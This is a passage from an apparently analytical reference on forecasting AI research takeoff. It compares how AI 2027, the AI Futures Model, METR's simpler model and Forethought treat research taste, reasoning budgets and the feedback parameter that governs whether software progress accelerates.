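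| Copies the chips could run at the standard budget | Best budget | Copies actually run | Research input at the best budget | Research input at a fixed budget of 1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3.3 | 0.31 P | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 P | 10 | 0.99 P | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 P | 51 | 2.0 P | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 P | 326 | 3.1 P | 5.7 | 1.7 |

If P stays the same, a thousandfold improvement in software takes the developer from the first row to the last. The number of copies rises only tenfold while the budget for each unit of work rises a hundredfold, so most of the growth goes into quality. The research input rises about sixfold, compared with less than twofold if that budget were fixed.

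Returns still fall at the best budget, but much more slowly than at the fixed one. In the third row, another 1% of software raises the research input by 0.2% at the best budget and 0.01% at the fixed one. With β at 0.5, the feedback parameter is about 0.4 instead of 0.02. Progress slows either way, because the logarithmic curve also flattens.

If the quality curve didn't flatten, r would not fall below a fixed level. If q were b^0.3, for example, the developer would add copies until λ(N) fell to 0.3, which happens when N equals P, and would use every later gain for reasoning. The research input would then grow as A^0.3, and r would settle at 0.6. For progress to keep accelerating with β at 0.5, the exponent would have to stay above 0.5 over an enormous range of budgets. Of the measured curves, only those for Hex and cybersecurity are that steep, partly because of the scales used.

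If P also grows, the budget rises more slowly. When P grows as fast as the number of copies the chips could run, which is the first of Trammell's cases, the developer stays in the same row of the table. When P grows with the square root of A, moving from the first row to the last takes a millionfold improvement in software.

Scarce experiments have a similar effect because they also make each extra copy worth less. In the CES function with ρ = −0.2, 1% more labour speeds up progress by 0.5% at the start, by 0.2% after a 900-fold rise in labour, and by 0.09% after a 90,000-fold rise. As long as reasoning improves the choice of experiments, the best reasoning budget rises with the workforce the chips could support.

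Time limits how far the developer can follow this rule. If a single chain of reasoning used 326 times the standard budget, a step that once took an hour would take nearly two weeks. The developer would therefore have to use most of the extra compute for repeated attempts, and would then have to pick the best one.

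## How do AI 2027 and its successor model represent research taste?

*AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), one of the forecasts behind the scenario, gives researcher quality its own number. It divides AI research into implementing experiments and selecting them. Implementation means coding, running and monitoring experiments. Selection means having ideas, deciding which to test first and working out what the results imply. Kokotajlo and Lifland call skill at selection research taste. They expect AI to master implementation first, because developers have plenty of code to train on and can check it easily.

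Some critics argue that the slowest remaining task caps any speed-up. If one task takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't shorten it, research can go at most ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that this holds only while the company keeps running the same experiments. If AI selected experiments that were N times as valuable, progress would go N times as fast, even if each one took as long as before.

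### Four milestones

A superhuman coder does coding tasks as well as the company's best coder and 30 times as fast, and 5% of the company's compute is enough to run 30 copies for each human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher is as fast and as numerous, but matches the best researcher at the whole job, including choosing experiments. On a logarithmic scale, a superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead in every cognitive task.

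| Milestone | Speed-up | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4 years (15% chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | – | April 2028 |

Each speed-up multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress at roughly constant compute. A speed-up of 5 means the company improves its algorithms as much in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it. Labour grows by far more than the speed-up. It grows 900-fold, the same factor as at Forethought's starting point.

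The 19 years come from assuming diminishing returns, with each equal gain in ability requiring the field's total research to grow by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that the field has done about ten years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher, and needs about five more to match the best, which is growth by a factor of 1.5. Two further gains of the same size multiply the total by 1.5 twice, from 15 years to about 34. Those 19 years of work would take nine months at a speed-up of 25 and four weeks at 250. The speed-up rises between the two milestones, and the median time in their simulation is 0.3 years. Three professional forecasters they consulted gave a median of one year.

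### Is the researcher's speed-up 25 or 417?

None of the coder's fivefold speed-up comes from better taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, and that waiting for experiments then limits progress. They estimate how much the company would gain by concentrating its compute on the most valuable project (1.5 to 3 times), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), wasting less compute (1.2 to 2) and testing more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). After a deduction because copies of one system share blind spots, the product is 5.8, which they lower to 5.

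The coder would also help a little with selection, but they leave this effect out. They put the coder's research taste at the 25th percentile of the company's researchers. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, which covers the period before the coder arrives, puts it at the 50th percentile or above.

AI 2027 uses three methods to estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would multiply the pace of algorithmic progress. The first gives 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. This includes the coder's factor of 5. Two of the other factors are for research taste. Better taste "via quantity" contributes a factor of 2 to 8, and better taste "via quality" contributes 1.5 to 5. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, taste contributes a combined factor of 11, and everything else beyond the coder contributes about 7.

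They say that 417 "feels too high" and forecast 25. A survey supports their doubts about multiplying long lists of factors. In March 2024, other researchers asked five current or former employees of frontier AI companies how much faster progress would go with 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. Their direct answers averaged about 5. When the same people estimated the separate gains, such as the gain from debugging experiments before running them, the product of their estimates averaged 14.

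Kokotajlo and Lifland's second method starts with every researcher working 30 times as fast. Each then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought, which they estimate cuts the gain to 7. (Their formula gives nearly 8.) Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the gain by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by 2.5. A penalty for lack of diversity then reduces the total to 26. The third method adjusts the survey of five employees in a similar way and gives 24.

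Forethought's exponents give similar values for the first two of these factors, 5.5 for the extra speed and 2.8 for the extra researchers, so the two groups agree fairly well about the value of more labour. Forethought's median speed-up at full automation is 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland's is higher, partly because they require every researcher to be as good as the best.

The factor of 3 also contains the closest thing in *AI 2027* to a quality curve. *AI 2027* attributes the factor partly to putting 30 times more thought into designing each experiment and more thought into analysing the results. If the whole gain came from extra thought per experiment, the elasticity of quality would be about 0.32, and the paper's range of 1.5 to 6 times would imply 0.12 to 0.53. These are upper estimates because the factor also includes stopping experiments early and doing theoretical work, and the factor itself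 is a guess reached by brainstorming.

The definitions also imply a reasoning budget, though nobody in the forecast chooses it. One "agent" may consist of several copies of a model, which might all attempt the same problem so that the agent can keep the best result. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that OpenBrain could run 200,000 copies at about 400 tokens a second, equivalent to 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed. Each agent then has four copies, and would take 16 minutes and about 1.5 million tokens to do eight hours of expert work. That is three times the average token count that Chan and colleagues took from RE-Bench.

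### From eight researchers to superhuman taste

Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median of the eight answers was 6.25 times. Taste alone, without engineering skill, accounted for 3.25 times.

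Most of the later forecast in AI 2027 depends on these two numbers, 6.25 and 3.25. The factor of 2.5 in the second and third methods is the square root of 6.25, because a real company already has researchers above the median. A superintelligent AI researcher is two more median-to-best gaps above the best human. Engineering is abundant by then, so AI 2027 uses the taste figure of 3.25 for each gap. Together the two gaps multiply the speed-up by about 10, from 25 to 250. With 6.25, the speed-up would have been nearly 1,000. For superintelligence, AI 2027 multiplies by a further 8, reduced from about 18 to allow for diminishing returns.

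Nobody has observed the answer to either survey question, because no company consists entirely of median researchers or entirely of its best ones. The respondents were also friends of the forecasters. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected an answer of 4, so the survey did raise their estimate. They point out that companies pay their top researchers far more than others.

To estimate taste beyond the human range, they reason from the distribution of human taste, which seems to have a long upper tail, with no sign that the best researchers are close to a limit. They guess that a thousand or a million Earths would produce someone with about ten times better taste than the best living researcher, and that AI could go well beyond any possible human. They believe experiment selection has room to improve at least 1,000-fold in total, though they call part of this reasoning "hand-wavy".

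### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model* (2025) to replace the model behind AI 2027. The new model uses equations that run continuously from the present to superintelligence, whereas the earlier one assigned a speed-up to each milestone. The project focuses on taste because it expects improvements in taste to drive any software intelligence explosion, and it considers taste a more natural unit than the number of parallel workers, which Forethought uses.

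The first step produces coding labour, L. Coding consists of many tasks, and AI systems can substitute for people on the tasks they are able to do. The AI's contribution to a task is inference compute multiplied by an efficiency that rises as AI improves. A CES function with ρ = −2 then combines the tasks, so extra labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another.

The second step combines coding labour with experiment compute, X, to give experiment throughput, F:

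F = [w × X^(0.65ρ) + (1 − w) × L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

Here w is a weight and ρ is about −0.155, so labour and compute are slight complements. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 are the default penalties for adding more compute and more coders.

Taste, T, enters in the third step, where it multiplies the whole of the throughput:

dA/dt = T × F × A^(1−β)

This is Jones's equation with T × F as the research input. Taste sits outside the CES function, so better taste also raises the maximum research input possible when experiments are scarce.

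The fourth step determines how good an AI's taste is. The model uses effective training compute, Z, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, A. Efficiency here means training efficiency. Taste then follows a power law:

T = c × Z^m

The constant c sets the starting level. The exponent m is the taste slope, the number of times taste doubles when effective training compute doubles.

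AI Futures Project bases this rule on the spread of human ability. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Between these points, taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.53. An AI's taste rises on the same scale by a fixed number of standard deviations each time Z doubles. The modellers estimated this number from how quickly AI systems had passed through the human range on various other measures.

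At the model's central settings, m is about 0.25. An AI's taste then improves by about 0.4 standard deviations per doubling of effective training compute, and rises from the median researcher's level to the top researcher's when Z increases about 200-fold. These two conversions are original to this reference.

During the transition, AI systems replace the human researchers whose taste is worse than theirs, and the company's taste is the average over the resulting mix of humans and AIs. Taste therefore improves slowly at first. The average human taste is about 1.09 under the lognormal distribution. An AI with median taste would replace half of the researchers but raise the average only to 1.23. An AI with a taste of 3.7, or 3.4 times the human average, would replace almost everyone and make the whole company as good as its best human researcher.

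Taste, T, depends only on Z, so inference compute does not affect it directly. Doubling inference compute adds coding labour, which raises F. The company could affect taste indirectly by using the extra labour to improve its software, which raises Z for the next generation of models. But in the model, an AI that thinks for a minute about which experiment to run has the same taste as one that thinks for a week, and a thousand copies that discuss the choice have the same taste as one.

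The model probably captures some of the effect of longer reasoning anyway. The modellers infer software efficiency from performance, using METR's time horizons, so the model can count extra tokens per problem as better software. The estimated taste slope could then be too steep or too shallow, depending on how the benchmarks treated token use.

### When taste alone keeps progress accelerating

Suppose that AI does all the research, and that training compute, experiment compute and coding labour stop growing. F is then constant, Z grows in proportion to A, and taste grows as A^m. The growth rate of software is

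(1/A) × dA/dt = constant × A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is larger than β. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity, because better taste is the only thing that speeds up research. The condition is the same as in Jones's equation, with the taste slope m in place of λ.

The central settings are m = 0.248 and β = 0.315. Because m is smaller than β, each doubling of software takes about 5% longer than the last. AI Futures Project reports this slowdown as 20% because it measures doublings of research speed, which happen once for every four doublings of software. The parameters are uncertain, and in 38% of simulations with Eli Lifland's estimates, m is larger than β and progress accelerates. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as in the 2025 forecast, where each doubling of research speed took only about 70% as long as the one before.

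The modellers attribute most of the difference between the two forecasts to the taste slope, m. The 2025 forecast had no explicit slope, but at a β of 0.315 its rate of acceleration would require an m of about 0.63, two and a half times the new estimate.

Takeoff can still be fast if the condition is not met. Software would have to improve about 38,000-fold at the central slope, or 15 doublings, to go from the taste of the best human to that of a superintelligent AI researcher, two gaps higher. If the first doubling took a month and each later one took 5% longer, all 15 would take about 22 months. This illustration leaves out the model's ceiling on taste, which would lengthen that time, and further gains from coding and more chips, which would shorten it.

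With Lifland's settings, the full model's median time from fully automated coding to superintelligence is about five years. Lifland himself forecasts two years and Kokotajlo a year and a half, both shorter because the model omits AI that improves and manufactures chips, as well as a shift towards research that needs less compute. Lifland gives a 60% chance that the transition takes less than three years, compared with 43% in the model.

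The taste slope has the largest effect on the length of the takeoff. The assumed ratio of the top researcher's taste to the median researcher's also has a large effect, because it determines how much each standard deviation is worth. The next table shows the effect of changing this ratio while keeping everything else the same, including the AI's climb in standard deviations. The calculations are original to this reference.

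| Taste of the top researcher (median = 1) | Taste slope, m | Time for each doubling of research speed, relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.17 | 1.76 |
| 3.25 | 0.22 | 1.33 |
| 3.7 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| 5.3 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.87 |

If the top researcher's taste were 5.3 times the median instead of 3.7, progress would no longer slow down. Answers from eight friends of the forecasters, or from a dozen respondents to a later survey, aren't enough to confidently distinguish these two values.

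Several other assumptions can stretch the takeoff beyond six and a half years, including the taste of the AI that first automates coding, the effect of having a tenth of the experiment compute, and the speed of research with unlimited coding labour. The modellers' 90% interval for that speed runs from 2 to 201 times today's.

The main changes in the 2026 quarterly updates are to the date of automated coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August, the project added evidence from coding speed-ups and company revenue, and its dates became slightly earlier again. An earlier date can shorten the takeoff even if the taste slope stays the same, because the modellers expect the supply of compute to grow more slowly later. In the December version, a small change to the assumed trend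 in time horizons delayed automated coding and lengthened the takeoff from 2.7 years to more than 4.

### A budget for choosing experiments

The equations have an obvious place for a reasoning budget. Let b be the budget for selecting experiments, relative to a standard of 1, and let q(b) be the effect on the quality of the choices:

T = c × Z^m × q(b)

No published model includes this term, and the calculations that follow are original to this reference.

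A larger budget for choices is much cheaper than a larger budget for everything. Most of an AI researcher's tokens probably go on writing code, running it and fixing errors. Suppose that choosing experiments takes 1% of them. A tenfold budget for those choices raises the token bill by 9%, because the 1% becomes 10% and the other 99% stays the same. With a fixed stock of chips, the company can then run about 8% fewer copies. At λ = 0.6, progress falls by 5%:

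1.09^(−0.6) ≈ 0.95

The larger budget is therefore worthwhile if it makes the chosen experiments more than about 5% more valuable. If the company gave all its research work a tenfold budget, the work would have to become four times as good to justify the increase.

In general, if choices take a share s of the tokens at the standard budget, the bill rises by a factor of 1 − s + s × b. Using φ (phi) for the share of tokens that choices take at the current budget, a further increase pays while

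μ × ε > λ × φ

This is the earlier condition with λ multiplied by φ. When choices take 1% of the tokens, the elasticity of quality only has to be above 0.006 (with μ = 1). After a tenfold increase in the tokens spent on choices, they take 9% of the total and the threshold is 0.055. The next table gives the best budget for three quality curves, all with s = 1%, λ = 0.6 and μ = 1.

| Quality of choices | Best budget for choices | Share of tokens spent on choices | Speed of progress |
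|---|---|---|---|
| b^0.1 | 20 | 17% | 1.2 times |
| b^0.3 | 99 | 50% | 2.6 times |
| 1 + ln b | 51 | 34% | 3.9 times |

With a budget for all research work, the first two curves are too shallow for longer reasoning ever to be worthwhile. Here even b^0.1, which rises about as slowly as the success rates in AISI's software engineering tests, justifies a twentyfold budget. The middle row's exponent is close to the 0.32 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's factor for extra researchers.

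The gain depends on the assumption that choices take 1% of the tokens, and nobody has published a measurement of that share. If choices already take 10%, giving them ten times as many tokens nearly doubles total token use, and the choices have to become 47% better to make up for it. Tokens spent on choices are also hard to separate from tokens spent on the rest of the work. If a researcher notices an odd result while fixing a bug and changes plan because of it, the same tokens went toward both the fix and the choice.

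The slowdown would be smaller still in the AI Futures Model, because coding labour has an exponent of 0.5 and is then combined with experiment compute in the CES function. If labour and compute matter equally at the margin, running 8% fewer copies slows progress by about 2%.

Whether any amount of inference compute would yield better choices is much less certain, since the measured quality curves come mostly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. *You can't skip exploration*, an essay on research taste, argues that even the best reasoner in the world, with as much general knowledge as everyone else combined, would still have to run experiments to learn facts that nobody knows yet. Better reasoning might help choose those experiments, but it works alongside taste that comes from experience in the field. On this view, q(b) levels off once the researcher has thought through everything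 that past results imply, and rises again only when new results arrive.

A modeller who adds q(b) to the equations also has to decide how a company divides its compute. The AI Futures Model gives fixed percentages to training, experiments and automated coders. Its developers have said that they did not have time to optimize the division, and that it was unclear what "optimal" should mean, since a company that cared only about its model at the end of the year would run experiments first and train last. They suspect the division is not the best one. Part of any gain from a selection budget might then come from correcting the division, which a company could do without a selection budget.

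### Does human variation predict AI taste?

The rule that taste rises by the same factor with each standard deviation has to hold far outside the range of human ability. In the AI Futures Model, a superintelligent AI researcher is about nine standard deviations above the median. If taste rises by a factor of 3.7 for every three standard deviations, this AI's taste would be about 50 times the median researcher's. No human has ever been that far from the median, so a survey of researchers can't show whether such an AI would choose experiments 50 times as valuable.

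The modellers reply that the model has a ceiling on taste, so the actual increase is slower than this calculation suggests. They also surveyed 12 people about researchers at different levels, and found that a standard deviation near the top of the range was worth about as much as one nearer the middle. The ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. This is some evidence that taste doesn't level off among the best humans, but it doesn't show what happens beyond them, where the slope matters most.

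Averaging the taste of all researchers may also be wrong. A few top people set the direction for everyone else in a laboratory, so they probably contribute more than their share of the headcount. If so, a company already gets much of the benefit of its best researchers, and an AI that matches them would add less than the 3.4-fold improvement calculated above. The modellers accept that a different way of combining researchers would be better, and say that modelling this accurately would require a separate experiment budget for each person and AI system.

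Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, considers how much research taste would have to improve to produce a very large speed-up. Even researchers with the best reputations have mixed success in choosing experiments. A 2,500-fold speed-up might come from choosing experiments ten times as well and learning five times as much from each, with the remaining factor of 50 coming from fewer bugs and other savings. This combination is possible in principle, but each factor is a separate claim about how far AI can exceed people, and the total is no more plausible than the least plausible factor.

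The modellers have also found faults in the 2025 forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The forecast left out diminishing returns, so AI that doubled the speed of research would have doubled the growth rate of software forever. A bug in the method for interpolating between present-day AI and the superhuman coder made the intermediate speed-ups too large. The takeoff forecast included diminishing returns, so it does not have the first fault.

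### A model without taste

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, from February 2026, has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Its author, Thomas Kwa, objects that the AI Futures Model is too sensitive to the trend in time horizons. Changing one parameter that describes this trend can move the predicted date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

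Kwa treats research as a single set of tasks, of which AI can do a share, f. People do the rest, and their labour, L, becomes L / (1 − f) as they concentrate on fewer tasks. The speed of progress is proportional to

(L / (1 − f))^α

and also depends on compute and on how far software has already come. The share f rises along an S-curve with effective compute and never reaches 100%. He regards early taste as part of the planning that coding requires, and ignores taste beyond the human level.

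With these assumptions, AI does 99% of AI research tasks by 2032 in the median simulation. Most simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, even without superhuman taste. Kwa concludes that extremely powerful AI is likely if these trends continue. He presents the model as a forecast only of when AI research becomes automated, because superhuman taste could make the takeoff that follows faster than his equations allow.

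α, the exponent on labour, shows how much he leaves out. His ranges put it between about 0.1 and 0.35. When AI does 99% of the tasks, effective labour is 100 times as large, and progress is 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Most of the growth in research output comes from extra compute. At an α of 0.2, labour would have to grow more than 240-fold to triple the pace, whereas in the AI Futures Model tripling taste alone would do it.

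## How does counting quality change the estimate of the feedback parameter?

The taste slope comes from the spread of ability among human researchers. Most other modellers take the feedback parameter from history, by comparing how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Jones's equation keeps growth steady only if E^λ rises in step with A^β, so for software that has improved at a steady rate

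r = λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and that r was about 1.4. These estimates imply that research effort doubled roughly every 13 months.

Nobody records the growth rate of software or of research effort directly, so a modeller has to decide which improvements count as software and whose work counts as research effort. Either decision can leave out quality.

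### Estimates from human research

The 17-month example is based on figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report that the pair's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last interval is entirely above 1. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software, which Forethought collected in early 2025, vary even more: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a common type of optimisation problem), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems.

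Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the authors who had published in each field. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas also helped. Chan and colleagues point out that the omission distorts r only if the neighbouring fields grew at a different rate. If they grew more slowly, total effort grew more slowly than the count, and the true r is higher. The average quality of authors may also have changed. A fast-growing field may take on weaker researchers, in which case doubling the headcount less than doubles the effort, and the true r is again higher than the estimate.

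Accounting for the growth in compute pushes the estimate the other way. Developers had far more compute every year, and some of the progress that modellers credit to researchers may have come from the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have fewer improvements of that kind to find.

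Counting authors also doesn't show how much of the research input is labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If an input's elasticity equals its share of spending, 1% more labour would raise research effort by only a third of 1%. In a takeoff where the stock of chips is fixed, only labour grows, so the feedback is a third as strong and central estimates fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. However, the rule that elasticity equals spending share applies to small changes at a company that divides its budget well, and labour's share could change a good deal once inference compute replaced salaries.

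### Quality missing from the output or the input

These estimates measure software by training efficiency. Better fine-tuning examples, or a tool that lets a model run its own code, can make the model a much better researcher without making training more efficient. A modeller who leaves out these gains will underestimate software growth and therefore r.

Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that language model pretraining, the main phase of training on text, became three times as efficient each year. Estimates for the whole development process are 3.5 and 10 times a year. If research effort tripled each year, as they assume, r would be 1.0 for pretraining alone, and 1.1 or 2.1 for the whole process. The same researchers produced all of this progress, so the choice of output measure alone can double r.

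Leaving out AI's own contribution to research causes the opposite error. If AI systems did some of the work and the modeller counts only people, the modeller underestimates how fast effort grew, and r comes out too high. OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, which suggests how large the error could be. If running AI systems accounted for 5% of research spending over those months, and every other input kept growing threefold a year, effort would have grown 2.1-fold in half a year instead of 1.7-fold. With software improving at the old pace, the ratio would be 0.73 instead of 1.

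Software may well have improved faster in those months too, which would restore some of the difference. This is why Cunningham and colleagues compare an efficiency estimate published in 2024 with growth in effort from before coding agents became common. The error hardly affects estimates for computer vision between 2012 and 2022, when AI systems did little of the research. But anyone who updates r with data from 2025 or later has to add AI systems to the workforce and decide how much work of their quality is worth.

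### From 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought makes the most explicit attempt to correct r for quality. Davidson and Houlden start with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 and adjust it in five steps.

| Step | Adjustment | r |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also yields more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and tools improve models after training | × 1.45 | 4 |
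| Compute for experiments stops growing | about × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger hardware to design algorithms for | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The increases multiply r by 2.9 and the reductions divide it by 3.4. The result is close to the starting point only because large corrections, most of them rough judgements, nearly cancel out.

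The reduction for experiment compute shows how rough these reductions are. The equation in Forethought's simulation gives labour and experiments equal weight. If useful experiments had multiplied as fast as researchers, experiments would have produced half of past progress, r would fall from 4 to 2 instead of 3, and the chain of adjustments would end at 0.8. The published reduction fits if useful experiments multiplied only a third as fast as researchers. Forethought defends a small reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are those near the size of the biggest training runs, and that the number of such experiments has not grown.

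The factor of 9/16 compares two estimates of how quickly training efficiency doubled in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling every nine months, while OpenAI, which held performance fixed, found one every 16 months. Forethought attributes the difference to larger hardware, which let researchers find algorithms that nobody could look for before. It concedes that the reduction may be slightly too large, because the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of performance shrinks over time.

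Evidence from language models supports a reduction of about this size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. On a logarithmic scale, progress for small runs was 44% as fast as for the largest, compared with 56% in Forethought's adjustment.

In an extreme version, an algorithmic improvement helps only when the developer also has more compute to train with, so capability would stop rising on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that developers may have found such algorithms because they expected to have more chips each year. A company that knew its stock was fixed would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do now.

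The final reduction in r depends on when full automation arrives. Forethought estimates that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches its ceiling, so r falls by a tenth of its value with each order of magnitude. It allows for three orders of magnitude by 2030. If full automation came in 2028, after about one and a half, r would be about 1.4 instead of 1.2.

### What a more capable model is worth

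Most of the effect of quality on the estimate comes from doubling the feedback parameter from 1.4 to 2.8. Forethought treats the better work of a model trained with twice the effective compute as worth N doublings of the number of copies. Forethought also estimates that the developer needs less compute to run this model, by a factor of √2, which is worth another half doubling, for a total of N + 0.5 doublings.

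Estimates of this total are about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments (N = 1.2) and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity (N = 2.0). Forethought gives more weight to the experiments and uses 2 (N = 1.5).

N is the same quantity as 6.5γ, which is between 1 and 2 according to the survey figures used by Cunningham and colleagues. The two groups therefore agree, though both estimates depend on small experiments, many of them on games. If training a better model saves less inference compute than these estimates imply, as some of the evidence suggests, N could be between 0.5 and 1, and the total would be only 1 to 1.5.

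The next table repeats Forethought's calculation with each value and keeps the other steps the same. It also gives the probability that r is above 1, assuming the uncertainty is still a factor of three in either direction. Forethought publishes only the third row.

| Doublings of copies that one doubling of training efficiency is worth | r | Probability that r is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing extra for quality) | 0.6 | 27% |
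| 1.7 (machine-learning experiments) | 1.0 | 51% |
| 2 (Forethought's choice) | 1.2 | 58% |
| 2.5 (human productivity) | 1.5 | 68% |

The break-even value is 1.67, almost exactly what the experiments suggest, so a modeller who relied only on them would expect progress neither to speed up nor to slow down. A modeller who gave quality no extra value would expect progress to slow down. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how much extra value the modeller gives to quality.

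The conversion also affects how fast the simulation starts. Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. It starts with a doubling time of eight or nine months for training efficiency, shortens it to six months to account for improvements made after training, and then halves it because better models are worth more than additional copies. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. Without the halving it would take about 23 days, so dropping the conversion gives a slower start as well as a lower r.

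### Efficiency without capability

Forethought checks its result by leaving out capability gains and asking how fast the compute needed to run a model of the same capability falls. It starts again from an r of 1.4 and lowers it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency should reduce the compute needed to run a model by only a factor of two to four. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to allow for techniques that reduce this compute directly, such as training a small model to imitate a large one, deleting parameters that contribute little, storing numbers less precisely, or reusing earlier calculations. Forethought concludes that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even if quality is not counted.

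The range of 1 to 2 is not comparable with 1.2, because it omits the reductions for compute, hardware and worsening returns. Applying them all lowers the range to 0.3 to 0.6. Without its doubling, the main chain gives 0.6, which is at the top of this lower range.

The full reductions may be too large for this kind of research. A developer can test a smaller or less precise version of an existing model without a large training run, so fixed experiment compute should matter less. Without that reduction, the range is 0.4 to 0.8. If fixed hardware also made no difference, it would be 0.7 to 1.4. An efficiency-only explosion therefore requires that most of the obstacles Forethought lists for training research don't apply to research on running models more efficiently.

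Few studies directly measure the compute needed to run a system at a given level of performance. Forethought's earlier paper cites OpenAI's finding that, for image recognition, this compute fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, halving every 15 months. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Running and training efficiency therefore improved at about the same pace, which suggests that Forethought did not need to lower its estimate from 1.4 to 1. But image recognition is a narrow task, and it is unknown whether the same is true of language models.

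### Longer reasoning and the copies it displaces

The factor of 1.45 accounts for improvements made after a model's main training. Forethought's example of what these techniques achieve is OpenAI's o1, whose results came partly from longer reasoning. Forethought argues that such techniques might be very valuable if they speed up thinking, but that their returns may diminish strongly without a better underlying model. It presents 1.45 as a judgement, not a calculated value.

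Forethought's conversion into copies handles longer reasoning correctly because it holds compute fixed. If a technique improves each copy's work but needs ten times the tokens, the developer can run only a tenth as many copies, so the conversion includes just the net gain.

The evidence on these techniques is harder to use in this way. Forethought's earlier paper reports that a single technique often lets a model outperform one trained with five times the compute, but this comparison leaves out the inference compute the technique uses. Suppose a technique is worth a fivefold gain in training efficiency and needs ten times the tokens. At Forethought's exchange rate of 2, the quality gain is worth 5², or 25, times as many copies. Each copy uses ten times the tokens, so the net gain is equivalent to 2.5 times as many copies. At an exchange rate of 1, the technique would be a net loss for research,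 because the quality gain is worth only five times as many copies.

Price data can have the same fault. Forethought cites an informal estimate that the number of tokens a dollar buys, from language models of equal performance, has doubled every 3.6 months. A reasoning model might match an older one on a test and cost the same per token, yet use far more tokens on each problem. If the number of tokens per problem doubled every year, the cost per problem would halve about every five months instead of every 3.6. Forethought used this estimate in settling on a six-month doubling time for efficiency, though it treated 3.6 months as too fast for other reasons.

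If the extra tokens accounted for the whole factor of 1.45, the estimate would be 0.8. It falls below 1 once a little more than half of the 45% increase comes from spending rather than better software. At least part of the increase surely comes from better software, because learning how to train models to reason shifted the quality curve, but the size of that part is unknown.

### Starting from capability

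Cunningham and colleagues take a different route, in which better software first makes models more capable and more capable models then make research more productive. Their condition for progress to accelerate without more human labour or chips is

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software) > 1

The return to research is λ/β, the r of the basic equation. The other two terms are elasticities, and software here means training efficiency. Assuming E = kA sets the product of these elasticities to 1, which reduces the condition to r > 1. Writing the elasticities separately lets researchers measure each one without converting capability into copies.

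Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. They set the elasticity of capability to software at 6.5, the same as its elasticity to training compute. The condition then requires the elasticity of research effort to capability to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Because they define capability as e^ECI, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

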